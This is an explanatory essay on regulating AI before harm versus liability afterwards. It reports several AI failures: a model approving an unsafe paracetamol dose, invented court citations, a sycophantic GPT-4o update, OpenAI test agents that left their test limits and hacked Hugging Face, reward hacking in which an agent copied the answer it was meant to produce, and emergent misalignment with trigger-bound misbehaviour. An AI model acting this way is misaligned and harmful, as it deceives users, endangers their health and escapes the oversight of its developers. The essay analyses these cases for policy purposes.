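# Regulating AI systems by anticipating foreseeable failures before harm occurs

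## What does it mean to regulate an AI system before it causes harm?

Ex ante (Latin for "from before") regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) means safety rules that a developer must meet before its system harms anyone, even if it never does. The alternative is ex post liability, under which courts make developers pay for harm after it happens. Many products fall under both. For example, a drug company needs permission to sell a new medicine, and patients who take it can still sue. People disagree about the right mix for AI systems, and much of the disagreement is about how much anyone can know about a system's failures before they hurt people.

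### From a wrong answer to an injured patient

A chat assistant that answers patients' questions about medicines can run on a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to produce more. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested eight such models on 230 everyday questions about two common painkillers. In response to one question from Reddit, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, approved taking 2,000 milligrams of paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US) at once, twice a day. The model checked only that the total of 4,000 milligrams stayed within a general daily maximum, but each dose was twice the single-dose limit of 1,000 milligrams.

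The failure mode, or the particular way the system went wrong, is that it checked the daily total but ignored the size of each dose. The hazard is the resulting state, in which a patient has the assistant's approval for a dose above the limit. The harm would be liver injury, which could follow only if the patient believed the answer, had enough tablets at home and swallowed them.

Engineers distinguish hazards from harm because they can control a hazard even when they cannot control everything that would turn it into harm. The *STPA Handbook*, a manual for one method of searching a design for dangers, defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss in worst-case surroundings. In one of its examples, a nuclear power plant's engineers cannot control the wind, and perhaps not the location of the nearest city, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive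 material, so the release is the hazard. Similarly, the developer of a medicine assistant cannot control which medicines a user has at home, but can control which doses the assistant approves.

If the patient takes the tablets and falls ill, that is an incident, an event in which a system caused harm or crossed a set limit. A rule might set the limit so that every approval above the label maximum counts as an incident, even if nobody falls ill. If the patient reads the packet in time and puts the tablets back, that is a near miss. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, written for the OECD, Perset and Aranda (2024) reserve "incident" for actual harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. They class near misses as "hazards", a term they use for events as well as states. Under their definitions, dangerous answers that no patient acts on would not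 count as incidents, however many there were.

### Paying afterwards or complying beforehand

Suppose the patient does fall ill, and sues. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI, sets out Judge Learned Hand's classic American test for negligence. A party is at fault if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. As a made-up example, take a filter for dosing answers that costs $200,000 a year and prevents poisonings that cost $500,000 each. Leaving it out is negligent if it would have prevented more than two poisonings every five years on average. For defective products, courts ask a related question, whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks of harm. Both tests require an estimate of what the developer could have expected, and the court makes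 that estimate after someone has been hurt.

An ex ante rule applies before anyone is harmed. If the law requires developers to test dosing answers before launch, a developer that skips the test has broken the law on launch day, even if every patient stays well. Liability can prevent harm too, because a firm that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to avoid causing them. The strength of that reason depends on what the firm knows, whether it could pay and whether victims would sue. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) uses these three factors and administrative cost to compare liability with regulation.

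### From a label to a licence

Ex ante rules come in several forms. From the lightest to the heaviest, the main ones are these:

| Form of rule | Example outside AI | The same form for a medicine assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | US over-the-counter medicines carry a Drug Facts label with doses, intervals and 24-hour limits | Publish how often the assistant approves prohibited doses |
| Incident reporting | Airlines report accidents and dangerous close calls to an authority | Report poisonings, and bad advice that a pharmacist caught |
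| Duty to analyse risks | Nuclear operators must show that certain risks stay below set thresholds | Search for ways the assistant could injure a patient, and record them, before launch |
| Technical standard | Aircraft in flight must keep a minimum distance from each other | Stay below a fixed error rate on a fixed set of dosing questions |
| Outside audit | An independent accountant checks a listed company's accounts | Give an independent tester access to the model |
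| Approval before sale | A US drug company needs the Food and Drug Administration's consent to sell a new drug | Launch only after a health regulator agrees |

The forms are ordered roughly by who decides. A label leaves the decision to the buyer, while an approval rule keeps the product off the market until a regulator agrees. Each form can be strict or lenient, though, and a strict technical standard can cost a firm more than a lenient approval process.

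Incident reporting belongs among the rules that apply before harm, even though reports follow incidents, because the duty to report exists from the start and can cover near misses, in which nobody gets hurt. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries and finds that they differ on basic matters such as who must report, whether reporters stay anonymous and what happens to a report afterwards. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out a common format for AI with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory.

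A mild duty to analyse risks only requires a developer to write down the dangers it can think of and file the document. Nuclear regulation is much stricter and requires operators to demonstrate that certain risks are low enough. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of what AI researchers have borrowed from nuclear policy, describes a proposal to require the same of AI developers.

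Proposals for AI usually combine several forms of regulation. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) called for safety standards, reporting to regulators, risk assessments and outside scrutiny, and considered licences. Its proposals covered only frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) instead sorts systems by what is at stake. It would require authorisation before sale for some machine-learning systems with significant or severe consequences, exempt simple rule-following programs that can do little damage, and leave spell-checkers, route planners and entertainment recommenders to ordinary lawsuits. A medicine assistant would be a strong candidate for the first group.

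### Products that nobody fully specified

Engineers of ordinary products start from a specification, build parts to meet it and test the result against it. A machine-learning developer instead sets up a training procedure, and the system learns its behaviour from data. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with help from more than 100 experts, notes that training goals often capture only part of what the developer wants. For example, the goal of predicting the next word in a text only partly overlaps with the goal of giving a patient accurate information.

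It is hard to say what counts as a failure in a chat assistant, because no one writes a full list of right answers. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) uses a standard engineering definition: a failure is a system's inability to perform a required function, or to perform it within specified limits. Medicine labels supply such limits for answers about painkillers, but nobody has specified any for most of the other things an assistant might say. The same model may also be drafting contracts and writing software for other customers, so a single fault can surface in all those places at once.

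Some failure modes are well known all the same:

- False statements, often called hallucinations. Training favours words that are likely to come next, and a likely-sounding dose can be wrong.
- Distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was trained or tested in and those in which people use it. Patterns that held in the training data may not hold for, say, a foreign brand name that hardly appeared there.
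- Sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or safety. Developers train models on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to like agreement.
- Reward hacking, or scoring well on a task's measure by means its designers did not intend. Training strengthens whatever raises the score, shortcuts included. On the painkiller questions, a program that answered "no" every time would have been right 49.6% of the time, ahead of one of the eight models and level with another.
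- Over-reliance by users, which psychologists call automation bias. Checking takes effort, and a confident answer is a reason to skip it. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when correcting them took extra work.

The list leaves out less dramatic failures, such as incomplete answers, that may matter as much. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* checked how Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini answered questions that patients ask about cancer tablets. The answers were mostly accurate, but the typical one contained only 61.1% (Copilot) or 73.8% (Gemini) of the relevant information. The worst gaps were in what precautions to take, so a patient could miss a warning even if everything in the answer was true.

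### What "foreseeable" can mean

The historical question of how many AI failures developers foresaw has no clear answer without a definition of "foreseeable". People use the word to describe a specific event, a kind of event, or a rate of events.

Nobody can foresee that a particular patient will ask an AI system about a 2,000-milligram dose on a particular night and be told yes. Nobody can foresee a particular car crash either, but governments still require seat belts.

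A developer can still know before launch what kinds of failure to expect, such as an assistant sometimes approving too large a dose. In the sense that matters most in law, a failure is foreseeable if a competent developer could have expected its general kind from what was known at the time. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) applies this idea to lawyers who filed court papers containing AI fabrications. It argues that fabrication can follow calculably from a model's architecture and input, which makes it a "foreseeable engineering risk" and rules out surprise as an excuse. The argument about mechanism is ambitious, but the conclusion hardly needs it, because once courts have punished several lawyers over such filings, another failure of the same kind cannot be a surprise, however the model works.

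Kousar and colleagues found that the eight models wrongly approved between 14.0% and 60.5% of the doses that the labels prohibit. A regulator could set a ceiling on such a rate, and an insurer could start to work out a price from it. But these rates are specific to the test. Half of the 230 questions had "no" as the right answer, real patients will ask a different mix, and most of the eight models were small or already old in 2026.

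Khlaaf raises the deeper difficulty that software does not fail at random as hardware parts do, so engineers cannot estimate its failure rate from roughly how long each type of part lasts. Software failures are systematic, meaning that they have a definite cause in the design and only a change to the design removes them. The painkiller results seem to fit that description. When Kousar and colleagues asked each question five times, the models repeated their own most common answer in 80.5% to 93.6% of runs, but the most consistent model was right on only 54.8% of the questions. If the failures are systematic, an assistant's failure rate depends largely on how often people ask questions it gets wrong, and it will change when the users change, even if the model does not. Khlaaf concludes that safety cannot be measured by treating software failures as random. A more modest conclusion is that a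 measured rate holds for a stated use and group of users, and needs measuring again when either changes.

Risk depends on the severity of failures as well as their rate. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* observes that recommender algorithms already fail about as often as the foods that face mandatory checks before sale. But a bad film suggestion does much less harm than unsafe food, and the paper accepts leaving entertainment recommenders to the courts.

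### Two objections

One objection to regulating AI before it causes harm is that the systems are too varied for common rules. A regulator can ask whether an aircraft or a drug is safe for its stated use, but general-purpose models have no stated use. Khlaaf argues that without an operating envelope, the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work properly, the risks of such models are intractable to evaluate because there are too many applications to consider. Khlaaf proposes defining an envelope for each application. That is feasible for painkiller advice, where the label already contains the rules, but it doesn't settle what a regulator should demand of the underlying model, whose developer may not know that anyone is using it for medicine.

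The other objection is that the failures cannot be predicted. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even sophisticated lists of risks and compliance procedures cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only in real use, and that scholars should give more attention to who pays, and how quickly, once harm has occurred. Bengio and colleagues partly agree, acknowledging that developers often cannot anticipate specific failure modes or show that they will not occur. Anderljung and colleagues also expect dangerous capabilities to arise unexpectedly, but they take this as a reason to regulate in advance. The two sides disagree about whether a rule can help with failures that its drafters could not have identified beforehand.

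## How many AI failures were foreseen?

Nobody has a reliable count, but several of the best-known AI failures came after warnings clear enough to act on, and at least one surprised most researchers. Four cases show the range: invented citations in court filings, sycophancy in chatbots, the July 2026 break-in at the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents, and emergent misalignment, a side effect of training.

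Three questions help to compare AI failures. Had anyone described the failure before the harm, in public or inside the company? Was the description specific enough for someone to identify a precaution? Could the people responsible have taken that precaution at the time? A developer can't act on a vague warning that chatbots make mistakes, and even a precise warning is of little use if nobody has a remedy.

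### Invented court cases

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 with a public warning that it sometimes wrote plausible-sounding but incorrect answers. Within a few months, lawyers in New York had used it to research a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca and filed a brief citing at least six court decisions that did not exist. According to Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material, the lawyers stood by the citations when the court questioned them. They also submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had made up too. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

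*Mata v. Avianca* became the landmark case, though it wasn't the first. Charlotin also lists an Australian appeal from May 2023 in which a man without a lawyer cited fictitious authorities. Eight days before the New York ruling, a court in Maine threw out a complaint that relied on invented case law and ordered the person who filed it to pay legal costs.

OpenAI's launch warning did not mention court filings, but lawyers are already supposed to read the cases they cite, and checking that a case exists takes minutes. This precaution was obvious and available to lawyers before anyone filed the first fake citation. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) recommends the same check and describes free tools for it.

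Developers had a harder problem, because hallucinations persist even with the usual remedy, retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up documents and bases its answer on them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research tools built this way still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

The software developer Simon Willison guessed in 2023 that publicity about the New York case would "inoculate" lawyers against the mistake. Willison (2025) called that assumption naive, because Charlotin had by then collected 116 cases. Robert (2026) reported in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that the total had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026.

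Most of these cases involve people representing themselves, according to Hicks, and they have no professional training that tells them to look up a citation. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) found the proofreading tool Grammarly among the programs involved. Its users had even less reason to be on guard, since a person who asks a program to correct grammar might not expect it to change the legal content.

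The failure has also become harder to catch. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a US appeals court's observation in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. Checking that a case exists won't catch a made-up quotation from it. Someone has to read the decision, which takes longer but is still an ordinary part of a lawyer's job.

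### Chatbots that agree too much

Researchers predicted sycophancy before they measured it. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, suggested that training models on people's ratings could produce answers that appeal to the raters but are wrong. Ethan Perez and colleagues tested the idea on Anthropic's internal models in 2022. They found that larger models repeated users' opinions back to them more often, and that training on human preferences did not remove this tendency and sometimes increased it.

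Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, gave Google's models false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All but the smallest model rejected nearly all of these when the user expressed no opinion, but the models tended to agree with a sum when the user claimed to agree with it.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In one experiment, they asked factual questions and then challenged the answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. In another experiment, a user's tentative suggestion of a wrong answer could lower a model's accuracy by up to 27%.

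To find the cause, they also took 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared, labelled them for 23 features such as truthfulness, and estimated how much each affected people's choices. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. The effect of any single feature was modest, though, at up to about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

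By the end of 2023, a developer could read how to test for sycophancy and download the test questions. Wei and colleagues had also found a partial remedy. They trained their models on examples in which the truth of a claim did not depend on the user's opinion, which reduced agreement with users on matters of opinion by 4.7% to 10.0%. Training took about 20 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model and six hours on 512 chips for the largest. The larger models became almost perfect on false sums, but the smallest began to agree with every false sum.

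On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started withdrawing it four days later.

OpenAI is fairly frank about how this happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Automated test results looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but managers launched the update anyway.

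None of OpenAI's pre-launch checks specifically tracked sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while", and its published rules for model behaviour prohibited sycophancy. OpenAI concluded that "we can't predict every issue", which is true but a weak defence here, because it had predicted this issue and other researchers had published a test for it 18 months earlier.

Sycophancy could be predicted without a complete theory of its cause. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) examined 13 versions of openly available models at different stages of training. Before any preference training, every model already deferred to claims in a user's question. Dropping a correct answer when the user objected was largely absent at that stage, but appeared in every version with later training. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reanalysed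 three collections of human preferences and found that people only somewhat preferred agreement, often in cases where agreement was appropriate. The 2023 explanation was therefore incomplete, but the failure was real and the test for it was valid.

The later lawsuits are harder to judge. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (2026) describes the case as putting chatbot sycophancy before a jury. Seven more suits followed that November, four of them over suicides. The Japanese site 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう (roughly, "let's remember who did what"), citing the Associated Press, records the plaintiffs' claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. A Canadian mother sued in June 2026 over her daughter's death (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging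 ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). In October Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits.

Families have also sued Character.AI, whose app lets people design their own chatbots. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* describes claims that teenagers died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the app. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. These suits are less closely related to the history of sycophancy research, because they also concern children's emotional attachment to chatbots.

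All these claims are allegations, and it can be very hard to establish why someone took their own life. The early research also measured wrong answers and biased feedback rather than this kind of harm, so a reader in 2023 would have had to anticipate that people in crisis would confide in chatbots. OpenAI says it had seen less use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a year before the update, but it was already testing how its models answered questions about suicide. By April 2025, the company knew that some users were vulnerable and that its models could be too agreeable, but it did not test for the two risks together before launch.

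### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The dates below come from Sabin's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

- **Late May:** An internal OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet when they were not allowed to.
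- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, which staff traced to test agents. The staff on call decided that they did not need to stop the evaluation.
- **8 July:** The main part of the attack began. It peaked between 11 and 13 July.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in.
- **17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.
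- **20 July:** OpenAI found evidence that the intruder was its own agents.

People inside the company had therefore seen agents breaking the rules of their tests about six weeks before the main attack. After the June alert, they also considered stopping the evaluation to investigate, but decided against it eleven days before the attack began. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI knew that it was responsible, which is one reason the case has become important in debates about reporting duties.

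OpenAI wrote that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. But the general danger was foreseeable in June. Staff had already seen agents get outside the limits of their tests, and an agent that can hack and has reached the internet is an obvious danger to somebody. The staff on call had no way of knowing that these agents would break into this company in July, but they didn't need that detail to see the danger.

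Researchers were writing about this general kind of failure, called reward hacking, by 2016. Sabin reports that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting results by methods nobody intended. In one example, an agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received full credit. In the weeks after the break-in, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during tests.

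### A result that few researchers expected

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment while studying whether models trained to write insecure code could describe their own behaviour. When the team asked the models how well they were aligned with human values, the models gave themselves low ratings, so the team decided to check whether those ratings were accurate.

In a 2025 experiment, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples. The examples were 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security holes the user wasn't told about. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The fine-tuned model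 said that AI should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice and praised Nazis.

In comparison tests, training on secure code did not have this effect. Insecure code was mostly harmless too if the user in the examples had asked for it, say for a computer security class. Training on lists of numbers with bad associations, such as 666, did produce the effect. The team could also tie it to a trigger, so that the model misbehaved only when the trigger appeared in a request.

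Before publishing, Owain Evans's team gave other researchers a long list of possible experimental results and asked them to rate how surprising each would be. The real results were on the list, unmarked, and the researchers generally rated them as highly surprising. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans calls this a "little survey" and says he knows of no theory that had predicted the finding. The survey is modest evidence that the finding was unforeseen, but few AI results have even that much evidence for such a claim.

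Other researchers quickly reproduced the result once it was public. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reported similar results after training GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and it is also more likely to get into training data without developers noticing. Evans (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, reported a stronger effect in the newer GPT-4.1. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that training on insecure code reduced alignment in all four model families tested.

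A reliable precaution has been harder to find. The natural one is to train the model on good examples afterwards. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested this with 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, and misaligned answers almost disappeared on the standard test. But when the researchers added instructions that resembled the original coding data, the model still gave substantially misaligned answers on two of the eight questions. A developer who ran only the standard test would have thought the problem was fixed.

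Emergent misalignment went from a surprise to a practical concern in about a year. Evans told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic had trained models to answer every request, including harmful ones, so that it could measure their dangerous abilities, and that the models had unintentionally become somewhat misaligned in general. Nobody could fairly have blamed a developer for missing this in 2024, but by 2026 a developer that retrained a model to do something harmful had good reason to check the rest of its behaviour.

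| Case | Described before the harm? | Specific enough to name a precaution? | Precaution available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citations | Yes, in general terms, when ChatGPT launched | Yes: look up every case | Yes for lawyers, only partly for developers |
| GPT-4o sycophancy update | Yes, in published research and inside OpenAI | Yes: test for sycophancy before launch | Yes for testing, partly for training it away |
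| Hugging Face break-in | Yes, inside OpenAI | Yes: stop the evaluation and investigate | Yes, but staff decided against it |
| Emergent misalignment | Hardly at all before 2025 | No | Only a general check after retraining |

In the cases with good warnings, the person who could have prevented the failure either did not know of them or was not persuaded. Lawyers did not look up their citations, OpenAI did not include sycophancy in its launch tests, and its on-call staff let an evaluation continue. More research into failure modes would not have helped much with any of these.

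### Counting repeats

Four famous cases can't establish how common repeated failures are. Incident databases are more useful for showing that a known failure keeps happening than for measuring what share of failures are new.

Charlotin's database is the clearest example, because it covers a single kind of failure. Robert reports that Charlotin counted 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By 23 November, he had logged only 117 in the fourth quarter, a pace that would give about 200 for the full quarter. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools for the decline. That is plausible, especially since more lawyers are using AI. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used it at work, up from 80% a year before. But the most recent counts are also the most likely to rise as people send in cases that Charlotin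 has missed.

The database has some built-in biases:

- **Detection.** Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on fabricated material. If nobody notices a fake citation, it doesn't count. Nor does one that a careful colleague catches before filing, which would be a near miss.
- **Access.** The United States accounted for 1,116 of about 1,600 cases in June 2026, or 70%, according to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Part of the reason is that court records there are easier to search.
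- **Unknown use.** Nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI, so the number of cases can't be turned into a failure rate. Charlotin himself thinks that the number is small, all things considered.

The count also depends on how a failure is defined. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that journalists searching published judgments found at least 25 cases affected by AI problems in 2026. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) gives a running total of 100 cases for the whole UK, including suspected ones. In one of the journalists' 25 cases, a police officer asked Microsoft's Copilot to make a victim's statement as "tear-jerking" as possible. That is clearly misconduct, but a different failure from a chatbot inventing a precedent.

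General databases cover far more kinds of failure and rely more on the news. The AI Incident Database's *Large language model developers* page includes entry 1375, about a school shooting in British Columbia in February 2026. OpenAI's systems had flagged violent ChatGPT conversations by a user whom it later identified as the suspect. The company banned the account but says it did not tell the police because it saw no credible and imminent threat. The entry contains 45 news reports. A less dramatic failure, such as a wrong answer about a medicine that makes one person ill at home, may attract none.

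Judging by its numbering, this database had somewhere over a thousand incidents by early 2026, covering all kinds of AI systems. In May 2026 Charlotin had 1,455 cases of one kind of failure in the courts alone. Judges publish accounts of what went wrong and almost nobody else does, so these counts don't show that AI does most of its damage in courtrooms.

Whether a failure counts as a repeat also depends on how broadly the database's editors describe it. The British Columbia case could be classed as another harm connected with a chatbot, or as the first prominent case of a developer flagging a dangerous user and not alerting the police. The share of failures that count as repeats could range from almost none to almost all, depending on how broad the categories are. The databases are good evidence that known failures recur in large numbers, but they can't support a claim such as "90% of AI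 failures were foreseeable".

### Hindsight bias and a fair test

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. This hindsight bias is a particular problem in negligence cases, which courts decide after the harm. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski demonstrated it with an imaginary flood in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). They asked one group whether a city should pay for extra flood protection, and about three quarters said a flood was too unlikely to justify it. Another group considered similar evidence, presented as a trial after a flood, and most found the city negligent for not having paid for the protection.

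Something similar happened with emergent misalignment. *On Emergent Misalignment*, a commentary that collects reactions to the paper, reports that some people on Twitter called the result obvious. Evans could cite the survey in reply. One commentator, Colin Fraser, had predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways, but the result still surprised him. His prediction was correct but too vague for anyone to work out what would go wrong or what to do about it.

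The survey is a good model for testing foresight because it mixed the real results with other plausible ones and collected judgements from people who did not know which were real. If anything, the test favoured the researchers, since it is easier to recognise a possible result on a list than to think of it unprompted.

For past incidents, investigators can partly check whether a failure was foreseen by using only documents from before the harm. The sycophancy case does well on this test because the main papers described the behaviour in detail in 2022 and 2023, before the harm occurred. Investigators also need to decide in advance how closely a warning must match the incident. For the Hugging Face break-in, "AI agents might do something unexpected" is too broad to count as a prediction, and "agents will break into Hugging Face in July" is far too narrow a standard. A reasonable standard would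 be something like "agents that can hack may leave the test environment and attack outside systems".

Any measure of foresight must also count the warnings that no failure followed. Someone who predicts every possible disaster will be right about a few of them, but won't help a developer decide what to fix first. The main gap in the evidence about Hugging Face is the missing count of false alarms. OpenAI picked out the alert of 27 June after it knew the outcome. The staff's decision to let the evaluation continue looks much more understandable if they received hundreds of similar alerts that summer, nearly all harmless, than if such alerts were rare. The observation from May counts against OpenAI either way, since agents had already reached the internet without permission.

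The four cases here are also a biased sample. Three of them became famous partly because people could point to the warnings afterwards, and the fourth became famous because it was a surprise. So "three out of four" is not an estimate of how many AI failures are foreseeable. To estimate that share, researchers would need to choose incidents at random, search the earlier records for warnings, and run the same search for plausible failures that never happened. If they found good warnings about as often for failures that never happened as for those that did, the warnings would be little help in predicting which failures will occur.

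## When should the law act before harm instead of waiting for lawsuits?

The law has good reason to act before harm when the threat of lawsuits wouldn't make developers careful enough and a regulator knows enough to write a useful rule. Neither condition holds for every AI harm. A large developer can pay for one patient's liver injury, but it might be unable to pay for the damage from a cyberattack that shut down a country's power grid.

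### Four factors

Much of the debate starts from four factors that Harvard law and economics professor Steven Shavell used to compare liability with regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether whoever caused the harm could pay for it, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

Liability leaves decisions about safety to the people who create the risk, which is an advantage if they understand the risk better than a regulator does. It also tends to be cheaper to run, because courts act only after someone is harmed, while inspectors have to check everyone. But the people who create the risk will spend too little on safety if they could never pay for the full harm, or if they expect to escape a lawsuit.

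Liability works well for a risk like chopping down a tree in the backyard. The person doing it knows far more about the tree than any official could, and if it hits the neighbour's garage, they can probably pay for the damage and can hardly deny responsibility. Liability works badly when a company exposes people to a carcinogen, because the harm may exceed everything the company owns and take many years to appear, and a patient with lung cancer may never learn whether the cause was the workplace, medical X-rays or neither.

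### Shavell's model

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, turned the first three factors into mathematics. A party, meaning a person or company that does something risky, spends x dollars on care. An accident would cause h dollars of harm, and its probability, p(x), falls as spending on care rises. The ideal level of care minimises the total of spending and expected harm:

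x + p(x)h

A party that faces only liability has a different sum to minimise. It pays for the harm only if someone sues, which has probability q, and it can't pay more than its assets, y. So it minimises

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. Such a party acts as though the harm were only q · min(h, y). It spends too little on care unless a lawsuit is certain and it could pay in full.

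A regulator, by contrast, can enforce whatever level of care it chooses, but it can't see how much harm each party would do. It knows only how harm is spread across all the parties, so it sets one standard for everyone, at the level that would be ideal for a party posing the average harm. As a result, safer parties spend too much on care and more dangerous ones too little.

In Shavell's example, an accident would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on the party, with equal numbers of parties at each thousand-dollar step. If a party spends x dollars on care, the probability of an accident is p(x) = e^(−0.1x), so each extra $10 cuts the probability by about 63%. The ideal spending for a party that would cause h dollars of harm is 10 × ln(0.1h), where ln is the natural logarithm. The average harm is $55,000, which gives a standard of 10 × ln(5,500), or $86.12. The ideal would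 be $69.08 for the safest parties and $92.10 for the most dangerous.

The table compares this standard with liability in two of Shavell's cases. It shows the average total cost per party (care plus expected harm), calculated from the formulas. If every party took ideal care, the average would be $94.62.

| | Liability alone | $86.12 standard alone |
|---|---|---|
| Assets of $80,000, 90% chance of a lawsuit | $94.73 | $96.12 |
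| Assets of $60,000, 50% chance of a lawsuit | $99.44 | $96.12 |

Liability works better in the first case because parties expect to pay for almost all the harm they cause, and each can match its care to its own risk. In the second case, a party that could cause $100,000 of harm acts as though the harm were only $30,000, half of its $60,000 in assets. It spends $80.06 on care and has a 1 in 3,000 chance of an accident, when the ideal is 1 in 10,000.

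Liability has the advantage because the parties differ in how much harm they would cause. If everyone would cause exactly $55,000 of harm, the standard would suit them all, and it would narrowly beat liability even in the first case, at $96.12 against $96.18. The more the parties differ in ways the regulator can't see, the worse a single standard fits. Differences the regulator can see matter less, because it can set one standard for medicine assistants and another for spell-checkers.

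Often the best policy is to combine regulation with liability. When parties have $80,000 in assets and face a 90% chance of a lawsuit, the best standard to combine with liability requires only $70 of spending on safety. It affects only parties that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm, because the threat of lawsuits makes everyone else spend more than $70 anyway. When parties have $60,000 in assets and face a 50% chance of a lawsuit, liability never makes anyone spend more than $80.06, so it adds nothing to the $86.12 standard. Shavell points out that real law resembles the first case. Many if not most risky activities face both regulation and liability, and a company that has obeyed the regulations can usually still lose a lawsuit.

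In a second version of the model, the regulator knows something the parties don't, as when epidemiologists know how toxic a chemical is and the firms using it do not. Parties who underestimate the risk will take too little care even if they are certain to be sued. In Shavell's numerical example, the best standard to combine with liability rises from $70 to $81 when accidents cost $10,000 more than the parties expect, and drops to zero when they cost $10,000 less.

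Shavell leaves administrative costs out of the formulas but estimates them in a note. With a 0.0003 chance of an accident and $200 to settle or try each case, liability would cost about 6 cents per party to run. Shavell gives 18 cents, apparently an arithmetic error. Checking every party's precautions would probably cost more. In the $60,000 case, the standard's advantage would disappear if inspections cost more than about $3.40 per party.

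### The four factors and AI

A company's ability to pay matters most for the largest harms. A company with $50 billion in assets has no more financial reason to avoid a $1 trillion disaster than a $50 billion one, since either would bankrupt it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) compares frontier AI with nuclear power, where the harm could also exceed what the whole industry could pay. US law caps liability for a nuclear accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry, even if the damage is greater.

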